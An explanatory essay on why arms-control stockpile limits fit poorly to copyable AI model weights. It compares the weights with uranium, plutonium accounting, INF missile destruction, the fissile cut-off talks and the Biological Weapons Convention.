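# Copyable AI model weights and the stockpile logic of arms control

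## What model weights are and how a stockpile limit works

Arms control is when states agree to limit the weapons they build, hold or use. Many agreements cap the number of weapons each state may have. Two states might agree, for example, to hold no more than 500 missiles of a certain type each, and use inspections or satellites to check that the other complies. The cap matters because a state with 500 missiles can do less than a state with 1,000, and because building another 500 takes factories, money and months of work that an outsider has some chance of noticing.

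Researchers and governments now discuss whether agreements of this kind could limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The natural thing to count would be the trained AI model, which is a computer file, but it is unclear what a cap on such files would mean. If a treaty allowed each state one copy of a given model, a state could use that copy to serve as many users as its computers could support. Ninety-nine more copies would not increase what it could do, so a cap of one would restrict it no more than a cap of one hundred, and neither would restrict it much. This is because of how developers make and run these models, and because stockpile limits depend on some conditions that missiles meet and files do not.

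### Training, weights and inference

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights hold what the model has learned and, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* explains, define how it behaves. Large models now have more than a trillion weights. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 2.8 trillion for Kimi-K3, both Chinese models.

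Training is the computation that finds the weights. The developer starts from random values and feeds the model text in short pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the token that came next and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. A later, usually smaller stage called post-training refines the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developers measure the size of the whole computation in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

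Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. The computer turns a request into tokens, passes them through the weights to get one new token, adds that token to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Each weight used contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and costs. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The computer reads the weights without changing them, so even after a billion answers the file is identical to the one that training produced.

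Both activities run on the same kinds of chip. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but a popular model gives billions of answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that inference takes up most AI computing. The share differs between companies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts inference at about 44 percent of computing at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with training and experiments taking the rest. The distinction matters for a treaty because a rule on training is a production limit, while a rule on inference is a use limit.

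### The stock balance

Stockpile logic is the reasoning that one can limit what a state is able to do by counting and capping what it makes and holds. In its simplest form it is a sum:

*next year's stock = this year's stock + production − use − destruction*

A state that begins the year with 400 missiles, builds 60, fires 10 in tests and scraps 50 ends the year with 400. Inspectors who know any four of these five figures can work out the fifth, and if the depots hold more or fewer missiles than the calculation gives, they have grounds to ask why. Nuclear inspectors keep stricter accounts of the same kind for uranium and plutonium, measured by weight.

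A stockpile total indicates what a state can do only if four assumptions hold. First, the items are countable, so an inspector can tell whether they are present and how many there are. Second, each new item takes effort to make, which keeps production slow and lets outsiders monitor it. Third, using or destroying an item removes it from the stock. Fourth, transfer is physical and leaves the giver with less, so a missile sent to another country is no longer in the sender's stock.

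Nuclear weapons fit this description fairly well. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats a point by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison that nuclear weapons differ from AI partly because they are physical and take significant infrastructure and resources to produce and maintain. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with earlier arms control on eight dimensions, adds that nuclear facilities and flows of material give inspectors physical targets. The fit is close enough for the sum to be useful, though states can hide missiles and an unfired warhead may sit in the stock for decades.

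Model weights undermine a stockpile limit because anyone who holds the file can copy it almost for free, running the model does not use up the weights, and a thief can take a copy while the owner still has the original.

### Copying

A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 10¹² bytes, or about 1 terabyte, and fits on a single consumer hard drive. At eight bits per byte, the file is 8 × 10¹² bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) per second can send it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

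Real files are similar in size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more weights than the illustrative model but stores them more compactly, at about half a byte each, and Zhu and colleagues give its size as 805 gigabytes. The same link would carry it in under 11 minutes. Links inside a data center are far faster. Zhu and colleagues started with one machine that had this model loaded and copied it to several others in the same rack, all at once, in about 0.32 seconds. In *fabric-lib*, Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a production system at Perplexity AI that sends the weights of a trillion-parameter model from the chips that train it to the chips that run it in 1.3 seconds. They wanted this speed because one kind of post-training changes the weights constantly, and the entire model has to be copied to the chips that generate answers each time.

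The first copy is expensive to make. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about $490 million to train its 2025 model Grok 4, using 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 246 million H100-hours. (The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and an H100-hour is one such chip working for one hour.) A state with 1,000 of these chips would need 28 years for the same run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which tracks the costliest run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, still puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so the estimate is not badly out of date. These sums leave out most of the work. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research,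 the generation of training data and similar work. Someone who copies the finished file, which takes 13 minutes over a network, gets the benefit of all this work too.

Because copying is free, the assumption that each new item takes effort to make holds only for the first copy of a model. Training that first copy is a large, expensive process that a production limit can target, so a limit could in principle prevent a model from being created. Once the model exists, the limit doesn't affect how many copies there are.

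Nuclear weapons designs can also be copied, but Sastry and colleagues note that access to them has often not been enough for a state to get the bomb, because it still has to produce the uranium or plutonium. Weights are more like the finished product than the design. Sastry and colleagues argue that a person with the weights and moderate skill in machine learning can bypass the huge computation that training needs. They see no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation to the release of a model's weights.

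Free copying also undermines the assumption that items can be counted, partly because it is unclear what should count as an item. To run a model, a computer must load the weights into the working memory of its chips, which makes a copy. Zhu and colleagues list the ordinary situations in which this happens: a service starts up, demand rises and the operator adds machines, a machine fails and needs a replacement, or the system drops an idle model from memory and reloads it at the next request. If loaded copies count toward the cap, the tally changes from minute to minute with the number of customers, and a cap of one would forbid normal service. If they do not count, the cap does not limit how much anyone uses the model.

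It is not obvious what counts as one copy. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the loaded DeepSeek model was split across four chips, with 217 gigabytes on each. That comes to 868 gigabytes, compared with 805 on disk, because the chips hold some of the weights in duplicate and in a different layout. An inspector could settle such questions by choosing a definition. Finding the copies would be harder, since any large disk might hold one. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models low on detectability and quantifiability, and computing hardware high on both.

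### Use, destruction and theft

Firing a missile reduces a state's stock by one, but running a model doesn't use up its weights, so the entry for use in the stock balance is always zero. States have to replace the missiles they fire, which keeps production lines open and gives inspectors something to look at. Weights don't need replacing, so inspectors have no replacement production to look at. Weights do lose value relative to better models as those appear, but the file can still do everything it could before.

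Destroying copies works little better. A state that destroys nine of its ten missiles in front of inspectors gives up nine tenths of its force, but if it deletes nine of its ten copies of a model, it gives up nothing, because the remaining copy can do everything the ten did and can be copied back to ten within two hours on the illustrative link. Each additional missile lets a state do more, whereas the first copy of a model's weights provides the full capability and further copies add nothing. Only a cap of zero would change anything, and to confirm zero an inspector must be sure that no copy remains anywhere, which requires far more than confirming that the copies on a declared list are gone. The Centre for Future Generations says that open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, come with ["no undo button"](Centre for Future Generations).

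The assumption that a transfer is physical and leaves the giver with less fails for model weights, whether they are stolen or given away. A stolen missile is missing from its owner's depot, and the total across both parties stays the same. A thief who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place and raises the total by one, so no later count of the owner's holdings will reveal the theft. Sastry and colleagues name hacking and insider espionage as the likely routes, and they expect a stolen copy to be hard to find because a single copy runs on relatively little hardware. Gifts also add to the total. A government that gives missiles to an ally has fewer for itself, which somewhat limits its generosity, but this restraint doesn't apply to weights because the government keeps all it had.

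### What remains scarce

A file on a disk does no work, however. It needs chips to run on, and chips are physical objects with a finite output. If one party is using a chip's computing power, Sastry and colleagues observe, nobody else can use that same power at the same time. A simple formula puts the two facts together:

*work done = possession × available computing power ÷ computing power per task*

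Possession is 0 for a state without the weights and 1 for a state with them, whether it has one copy or a thousand.

A state with the weights and 1,000 H100 chips could in theory perform about 1.7 × 10²³ low-precision operations (FLOP) a day, since each chip is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ per second. Real inference falls well short of this. In its study of OpenAI, Epoch AI assumed that chips achieve between 5 and 30 percent of their rated speed, and estimated that the equivalent of 480,000 H100s performs around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At that rate, 1,000 chips would perform about 2 × 10²² FLOP a day, roughly an eighth of the theoretical figure.

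The same study estimates that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token and uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. With middling values of 300 billion FLOP and 500,000 tokens, one task takes 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Dividing the daily supply by this gives about 130,000 tasks a day, about as many as 17,000 people would do in eight hours. The uncertainty is large, since the ends of Epoch AI's ranges give anything from about 35,000 to 2 million tasks a day, and the figure covers only tasks the model can do.

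The uncertainty does not affect how the total depends on each term. Without the weights, the state completes no tasks. Once it has them, a second copy of the file leaves the total at 130,000, while a second thousand chips doubles it.

Memory is a major reason chips fall short of their rated speed. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the weights it needs and its stored record of the conversation so far, and its arithmetic circuits often sit idle while it does. Epoch AI modeled this for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and found that moving the data took longer than the arithmetic when generating text. After comparing its predictions with 111 measured runs, it cut its estimate for a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The estimate for all such recent chips in the world drops from 20 billion output tokens per second to 500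 million when the input grows from 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

Memory capacity matters as well as memory speed. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that an inference system can run out of memory capacity before it fully uses its processing power or memory bandwidth. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the illustrative 1-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them to hold its weights, or 16 if the chips come in servers of eight. In such servers, the hardware limits the state with 1,000 chips to about 60 loaded copies at once, however many it has on disk.

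Forecasts of how much AI the world could run start from hardware for the same reason. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI agents, meaning continuously running sessions of a model, could work at the same time. They took projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory through 2027, worked out how many chips that memory could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents per chip. The result was tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. The calculation does not use the number of copies of the weights. The hardware is also expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, for training and inference together.

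Chips thus meet many of the conditions for a stockpile limit. They are countable and hard to make, and a state that ships them abroad has fewer at home, which is why *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and other proposals compare chip controls to controls on nuclear material. The comparison is imperfect because a chip can be used repeatedly, so in this respect it resembles a factory more than a round of ammunition. Its owner can also rent it over a network to a user in another country without shipping anything across a border.

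A fixed cap on chips would not fix the amount of work they do either. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that worldwide AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the work done per unit of capacity is rising too. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that inference capacity, measured for agents, grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of nominal computing power was doing almost 1.8 times as much work as a year before. At that rate, a state that kept exactly to its 1,000 chips' worth of computing power would still see its daily output rise by more than three quarters in a year.

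## Counting nuclear material and missiles, 1946 to 1995

The choice between controlling chips and controlling weights resembles one governments faced at the start of the nuclear age. Anyone could write down what they knew about atomic bombs and pass it on, but uranium had to be mined. The officials and scientists who drew up the first control plans in 1946 chose to control uranium and the plants that processed it. Later negotiators similarly counted plutonium, missiles and launchers.

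### Controlling uranium instead of secrets

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the United Nations had just created a commission to propose controls on them. A State Department committee asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to work out what the United States should propose. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) did not expect secrecy to protect anyone for long, because competent scientists around the world already knew most of the underlying physics.

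Their study became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after the chairmen of the committee and of the consultants. It divides the American monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. Theoretical knowledge could be passed on by word of mouth, in a formula or in a written note. The consultants guessed that a rival who received it might save a year or so, or possibly no significant time, and would still need a major program lasting many years to produce a bomb. The committee's covering letter similarly estimates that the facts the United States would have to disclose for the UN talks might shorten a five-year program by up to a year.

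Uranium was a much better material to control. Barnard and colleagues explained that it is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. Both occur in high concentrations only under special geological conditions, so an international body would have a limited number of places to survey.

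However, the consultants did not think inspection alone would be enough. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, so a peaceful program and a bomb program look the same for much of their course, and inspectors would have to judge what the owner intended. Guarding a single enrichment plant against diversion would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, until it could no longer recognize a new kind of plant. The consultants therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Any state that opened its own uranium mine would then be in violation, whatever it planned to do with the ore, and other states would have an early and unambiguous warning.

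The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the UN commission on June 14, 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he added penalties that no great power could veto. He thought another country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch but only 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American program, neither side changed its position in the next six months. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on December 31, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The document collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* adds that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully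 but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Because the two sides disagreed about the veto and the order of the steps, we can learn little from the plan's failure about whether controlling uranium would have worked.

The technical argument of 1946 depended on the copyable part of a bomb program being of little use by itself. Documents saved a rival perhaps one year in five, partly because bomb-making also takes practical skill that nobody writes down. Someone who copies an AI model's weights saves the entire training run and the research behind it. The closest counterpart to uranium in AI is therefore the chip. Klyman and Piliero (2024) make the same comparison in *AI and the A-bomb*, noting that advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are a finite physical input that the end product requires. They add that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are fairly easy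 to notice when they cross a border, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly.

A treaty could make possession of certain weights a violation in itself, as the 1946 plan proposed for uranium mines. Inspectors would then not have to argue about intentions. They would not get the same early warning, though, because a mine is large and has roads leading to it, while a file of weights looks like any other file from outside the computer.

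### How inspectors account for plutonium and uranium

After the Baruch Plan failed, states built and owned their own nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. This is close to the arrangement of national plants and international inspectors that the consultants of 1946 had rejected, and the IAEA has had to make it work mostly through bookkeeping. The IAEA's model text for safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), defines the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. It calls material accountancy a measure of fundamental importance, with containment (such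 as seals) and surveillance (such as cameras) as complements.

The state first declares what nuclear material it has and where, and divides its plants into areas small enough to keep separate books for. In each area the operator measures what comes in, what goes out and what is lost, and periodically takes a physical inventory. IAEA inspectors check the books against the state's reports, then weigh items, take samples for analysis and measure radiation to see whether the material matches the books. Material leaves the account when another state takes responsibility for it, or when the IAEA determines that it has been consumed or diluted beyond use.

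At the end of the period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for, which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as

*material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory*

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. The books then show 130 kg. The operator measures all the plutonium on site and finds 127.5 kg, so 2.5 kg is unaccounted for.

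Whether 2.5 kg is alarming depends on how well the plant can measure plutonium and how much a bomb needs. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses along the way. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235. The glossary gives an expected measurement uncertainty of 0.5 percent for a plant of this kind, which is a standard deviation of 2 kg for the 400 kg that passed through. According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary, inspectors usually accept a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this puts the alarm threshold at about 3.3 kg. The missing 2.5 kg is below the threshold and is probably measurement error. If someone had taken 8 kg, the gap would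 exceed the threshold about 99 times in 100.

The method works much less well at larger plants. For a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel, the glossary's expected uncertainty is 1 percent. The standard deviation is therefore 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, and the alarm threshold rises to about 132 kg. A theft of 8 kg would set off the alarm only about 6 times in 100, barely more often than when nothing is missing. Because an annual balance is nearly useless for detecting the loss of one bomb's worth at such a plant, inspectors have to rely on more frequent measurements, seals and cameras. This problem doesn't arise with separate, intact items such as sealed fuel assemblies, because inspectors can count them, and the IAEA expects the difference between the count and the records to be exactly zero.

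Inspectors also have deadlines, based on the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The glossary puts this at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for most of their compounds, one to three months for material in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA's 2001 edition sets goals for detecting a sudden diversion: one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium without substantial radioactive fission products, including plutonium separated from spent fuel; three months for either material in spent fuel; and one year for material that must first be enriched further or irradiated in a reactor. A month is longer than a state would need to convert plutonium metal, but the goal is based on the assumption that states will not accept or pay for inspections much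 more often than monthly.

Model weights would be much easier to measure than plutonium, because a computer can confirm with no measurement uncertainty that a file matches a reference copy. But a material balance detects missing material, and copying a file leaves the original in place, so the amount unaccounted for would stay at zero. The IAEA's detection deadlines would also fail, because a thief who already has suitable chips could run the model within hours of receiving it. The IAEA's method suits chips better because they are separate items, like fuel assemblies, so a count that comes up 50 short means that 50 chips are somewhere else.

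### Destroying missiles under the INF Treaty

IAEA safeguards track material that states may keep for peaceful purposes, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of weapon. The treaty, signed in December 1987, covers ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers (Reagan Library, 1987). Each side had 18 months to eliminate those with ranges up to 1,000 kilometers and three years for the rest, and neither could produce or flight-test such missiles again. The summary *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the total at 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet.

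Before the parties could destroy all the missiles the treaty covered, they had to agree on what counted as one. A missile can be stored in separate stages, and a closed canister may be empty. The treaty counts the longest stage of a disassembled ballistic missile as a complete missile. It counts a launch canister for an intermediate-range missile as containing one unless the owner proves it is empty. If one missile of a type has the prohibited range, the treaty treats every missile of that type as having it. These rules settle doubtful cases against the owner, so inspectors do not have to open everything.

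Under the INF Treaty, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, with their locations, and updated it every six months. Missiles had to stay at the listed sites, except when moving between them, which could take no more than 25 days. The owner announced each elimination at least 30 days ahead and reported it within 48 hours. Inspectors checked the initial lists, watched the eliminations, confirmed that bases had closed and made visits at short notice. They also monitored the gates of one former missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check compliance with the production ban, as the encyclopedia entry *INF Treaty* describes. Gate monitoring mattered at Votkinsk because the plant still made a permitted long-range missile, one stage of which looked much like a stage of the banned SS-20.

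*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty and its successors. These systems detected all of the few attempts at serious violation. The United States still left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. New START, signed in 2010, applied similar methods to long-range forces and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026.

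A limit of zero on missiles can work despite a little cheating. If the Soviet Union had hidden ten of its 1,846 missiles, it would have kept about half a percent of the force and would have needed a factory to make more. A limit of zero on copies of a model would fail if its owner hid a single copy. Verifying deletions is also a hard technical problem, and inspectors might not be able to do it at all.

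### Weapons that peacetime does not use up

Running a model does not use up its weights. In practice, most of the weapons that treaties limit are not used up either, so this durability is not another break with arms control. A nuclear missile deters throughout its service life by standing ready. It ages and crews replace parts, but deterrence does not reduce the number of missiles.

In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported that the government had acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium since the 1940s. Only 3.4 tonnes of this, about 3 percent, went into the bomb dropped on Nagasaki and into nuclear tests. Civil reactors, by contrast, consume their fuel, which is why the IAEA's rules have a provision for ending safeguards on consumed material. Military stocks have depended almost entirely on what states produced and what they chose to dismantle.

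Negotiators could therefore limit nuclear weapons even though the weapons were not being used up. They relied on production being slow and visible, and on destroyed missiles being impossible to restore. Model weights never wear out, but they would be no harder to limit than warheads if each additional copy took a year to make. The difficulty comes from copying, and the durability of weights matters mainly because one surviving copy can be used to make new ones indefinitely.

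However, states would presumably resist a limit on running models more than a peacetime limit on warheads. A model does useful work every day that it runs, so the limit would reduce a state's daily output. Limiting warheads in peacetime barely affects that output, because a warhead in storage matters only through what others fear it might do.

### Stopping production and leaving old stocks alone

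The proposed fissile material cut-off treaty is probably the closest nuclear parallel to a halt on AI training. It would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The UN General Assembly called for such a treaty in December 1993, and the job of negotiating it went to the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador there, consulted the members on what the talks should cover. In March 1995 he reported that they had agreed on a mandate to negotiate an internationally verifiable ban that would apply equally to all states.

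The members had not agreed about existing material. Some delegations wanted the treaty to cover only future production. Others wanted it to cover past production as well, and some also wanted rules on how states managed their stocks. Shannon left the question open. The mandate did not mention stocks, and his report recorded that the mandate did not stop any delegation from raising them. This let the members accept the mandate, but it moved the dispute into the negotiations, which never properly began. Pakistan, whose stock was smaller than India's, objected most persistently to a treaty that left out existing material.

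Invented figures illustrate the objection. Suppose one state has 1,000 kg of weapons plutonium and its neighbor has 100 kg. At 8 kg per significant quantity, the first state has 125 and the neighbor has 12. A cut-off that ignores stocks makes the ratio permanent, and the neighbor has good reason to call it unfair. But the arrangement is at least stable. Stored plutonium does not multiply, so twenty years later the first state still has at most 125 significant quantities. Its rivals can decide whether to accept that number, and a government that thinks 125 is too many can still see the value of preventing 250.

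A halt on training would not freeze AI capability in this way. Suppose the first state has a powerful model and 1,000 chips when the halt begins, and the neighbor has as many chips but a much weaker model. If the first state installs another 9,000 chips, it can do about ten times as much work with the same weights, without new training. If the neighbor steals the weights, it matches the first state's original capability in an afternoon. A treaty can leave old nuclear stocks for later because their quantity is fixed, but old weights can be copied, so a halt that ignores them controls neither how much their owners do with them nor who else gets them.

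A halt on training would still hold back models more capable than any that exist, though it would not limit the number of copies. The fissile cut-off would limit only the quantity of material, and states could still rework old plutonium into better warheads. For people who worry mainly about the next generation of models, a limit on capability may be more valuable than a limit on quantity. The halt would have some gaps, since developers can improve an existing model through post-training at a fraction of the original cost, and negotiators would have to decide how much post-training counts as production.

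### Proving that nothing is missing from the declaration

An accurate count of declared items can still miss a hidden plant. Inspectors distinguish between correctness, which means that the declared items are counted accurately, and completeness, which means that everything has been declared. Until the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on correctness, and Baker finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. In response, the IAEA began a program in 1993 to check completeness as well. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which states report more and inspectors may visit more places.

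South Africa was an early and unusually difficult case for the IAEA. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its stock of highly enriched uranium, which a pilot plant had been producing since the late 1970s without international inspection. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs. Inspectors could measure the uranium South Africa declared, but they also had to determine whether the country had ever had more.

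They went through the plant's old operating records and compared what had gone in with what had come out. An enrichment plant does not create uranium-235, so all of the isotope that goes in must end up in the product or the depleted waste, apart from small losses. Suppose a plant processed 100,000 kg of natural uranium, which at 0.7 percent contains 700 kg of uranium-235. If 99,600 kg of waste remains and contains 0.40 percent, it accounts for about 398 kg, and the product should contain the other 302 kg. If the waste actually contains 0.41 percent, the figure for the product falls by 10 kg. An error of one hundredth of a percentage point therefore changes the estimate by two fifths of a significant quantity, and records from a plant's early years are rarely that accurate.

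The IAEA's first calculations for South Africa showed an apparent discrepancy in uranium-235. After more work on the records, the agency concluded in 1993 that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with what South Africa had declared. This finding did not prove that nothing was missing, and it depended on a government that wanted inspectors to believe it and opened its sites and files to them.

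Where records are missing or doubtful, inspectors may be able to use physical evidence. In 1993 the American physicist Steve Fetter proposed a method he called nuclear archaeology. Many reactors that produce plutonium for weapons have a core of graphite blocks. The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also strike trace impurities in the graphite, such as boron, and change the proportions of their isotopes. By sampling the blocks at many points, analysts can estimate how many neutrons passed through them over the reactor's life, and therefore how much plutonium it made. This evidence remains even if the reactor's owner has destroyed the records, provided that nobody has dismantled the core.

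The method is accurate to within a few percent, but in a large arsenal even that error can amount to enough material for many bombs. An error of 2 percent on 100 tonnes of plutonium is 2 tonnes, or 250 significant quantities. States' own records are no better. The American account of 1996 includes a difference of 2.8 tonnes, about 350 significant quantities, between what the records showed and what the department could find. Such gaps are awkward but small relative to the stockpile, since a state that could be hiding 2 percent of its past production has at most about 2 percent more material than it admits to.

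Past training leaves some evidence of this kind. Inspectors who knew how many chips a data center had, when it got them and how much electricity it drew could work out the largest training run it could have completed, which would help them check a production limit. They could not learn from these records what the chips had computed, because a chip, unlike a graphite block, keeps no lasting record of its past work unless someone has set it up to keep one. They also could not detect copying, which takes too little time and electricity to show up in such records, and a state that left even one copy out of its declaration would be hiding the model's full capability.

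Baker argues that a verification system for AI could begin small and incomplete, as the nuclear ones did. Inspectors started with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's nuclear plants, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He proposes using chips to verify compliance with rules on AI training, and the nuclear precedent fits that proposal fairly well, since an inspector who overlooks 2 percent of the chips has overlooked about 2 percent of the computing power. The early nuclear systems also left time to discover violations, because building a bomb took years even after a state had evaded inspectors. In every case Baker reviewed in which safeguards had missed an undeclared site, someone discovered the program, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. A state that got a copy of a finished AI model past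 inspectors, however, could start using it the same day.

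## Banning weapons that can be regrown or remade, 1972 to 2023

Nuclear inspectors can tolerate small errors because a little missing plutonium makes only a few bombs. Inspectors have no such margin with biological weapons, because bacteria and viruses multiply. A laboratory that keeps a seed culture, one small tube of a dangerous bacterium, can grow as much of it as its tanks will hold. Germs are therefore the closest physical precedent for model weights, and the states that agreed in 1972 to ban them as weapons did not try to limit them by counting.

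### A ban based on purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but let states make and keep them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) closed that gap. It opened for signature in April 1972, entered into force in March 1975 and now has 189 member states, according to the *Biological Weapons Convention* page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). In Article I, each member promises never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

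The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, so a state can violate it at any stage. A state violates it by developing a weapon it never produces, or by keeping one old culture for hostile use after closing the factory. The treaty sets no permitted number of biological weapons for inspectors to check.

Article I bans biological agents by their intended purpose instead of by a fixed list, an approach lawyers call a general purpose criterion. The same bacterium can be legal for making vaccines but illegal if its owner intends to use it as a weapon. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) argue in *The INTENT Framework* that this criterion has let the treaty keep up with science. The treaty covers agents made with CRISPR gene editing and pathogens designed with AI if someone makes them for hostile use, even though nobody had heard of either in 1972.

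The disadvantage is that intent is hard to prove, and members can disagree about what the treaty covers. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest on Cuban fields from aircraft. Bijl and colleagues report that in the meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands said the treaty did not cover insects.

Article I mentions quantities but gives no figures, and a cap in tonnes would have meant little. Suppose a bacterium doubles every hour in a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes. With enough tanks and nutrients, a state that had kept to a one-gram limit could have about a tonne after 20 doublings, or 20 hours. If the limit were a kilogram, the state would reach a tonne only ten hours sooner.

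In the 1990s, delegates negotiating an addition to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) argued about whether to use threshold quantities for biological agents. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1997) records both sides. Opponents pointed out that microbes replicate, so a laboratory could go from below a limit to above it within hours. They added that the amount needed for peaceful work depends on the work, and that holding even a tiny amount could violate the treaty if it was meant for a weapon. Supporters replied that effective verification was impossible without thresholds, and that the group's mandate required it to consider them.

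Russia wanted to go further and treat any facility that held less than the threshold as compliant. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that this would have created legal "safe harbors" where offensive work could not be challenged. A cap on something that multiplies can therefore be worse than no cap, because it makes the seed culture legal.

A more practical but disputed clause in the same draft would have made states declare certain facilities with a production capacity of 100 liters or more. Tank size limits how much bacteria a state can grow at once, much as chips limit how much work it can get from a model. But the threshold would only have determined which sites a state had to report. Nobody proposed a worldwide cap on fermenters, which makers of vaccines, antibiotics and beer all need.

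### Why inspections did not follow

The treaty has no inspectors. MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life* explains that the treaty's negotiators considered verification unnecessary because they believed biological weapons had little military value. The United States had already given up its own program in 1969. A member that suspected another of cheating could consult it or ask the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, to investigate.

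In the early 1990s governments learned that Iraq and the Soviet Union had both run large secret programs. A special conference in September 1994 agreed on a mandate to negotiate ways to strengthen the treaty (quoted in part in Dando and Whitby 2024, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*). Talks began in 1995 on a protocol under which states would declare relevant sites, accept visits, and allow investigations where there were suspicions. Its supporters wanted any government considering a secret program to be less confident of hiding it, though they did not expect to catch every violation.

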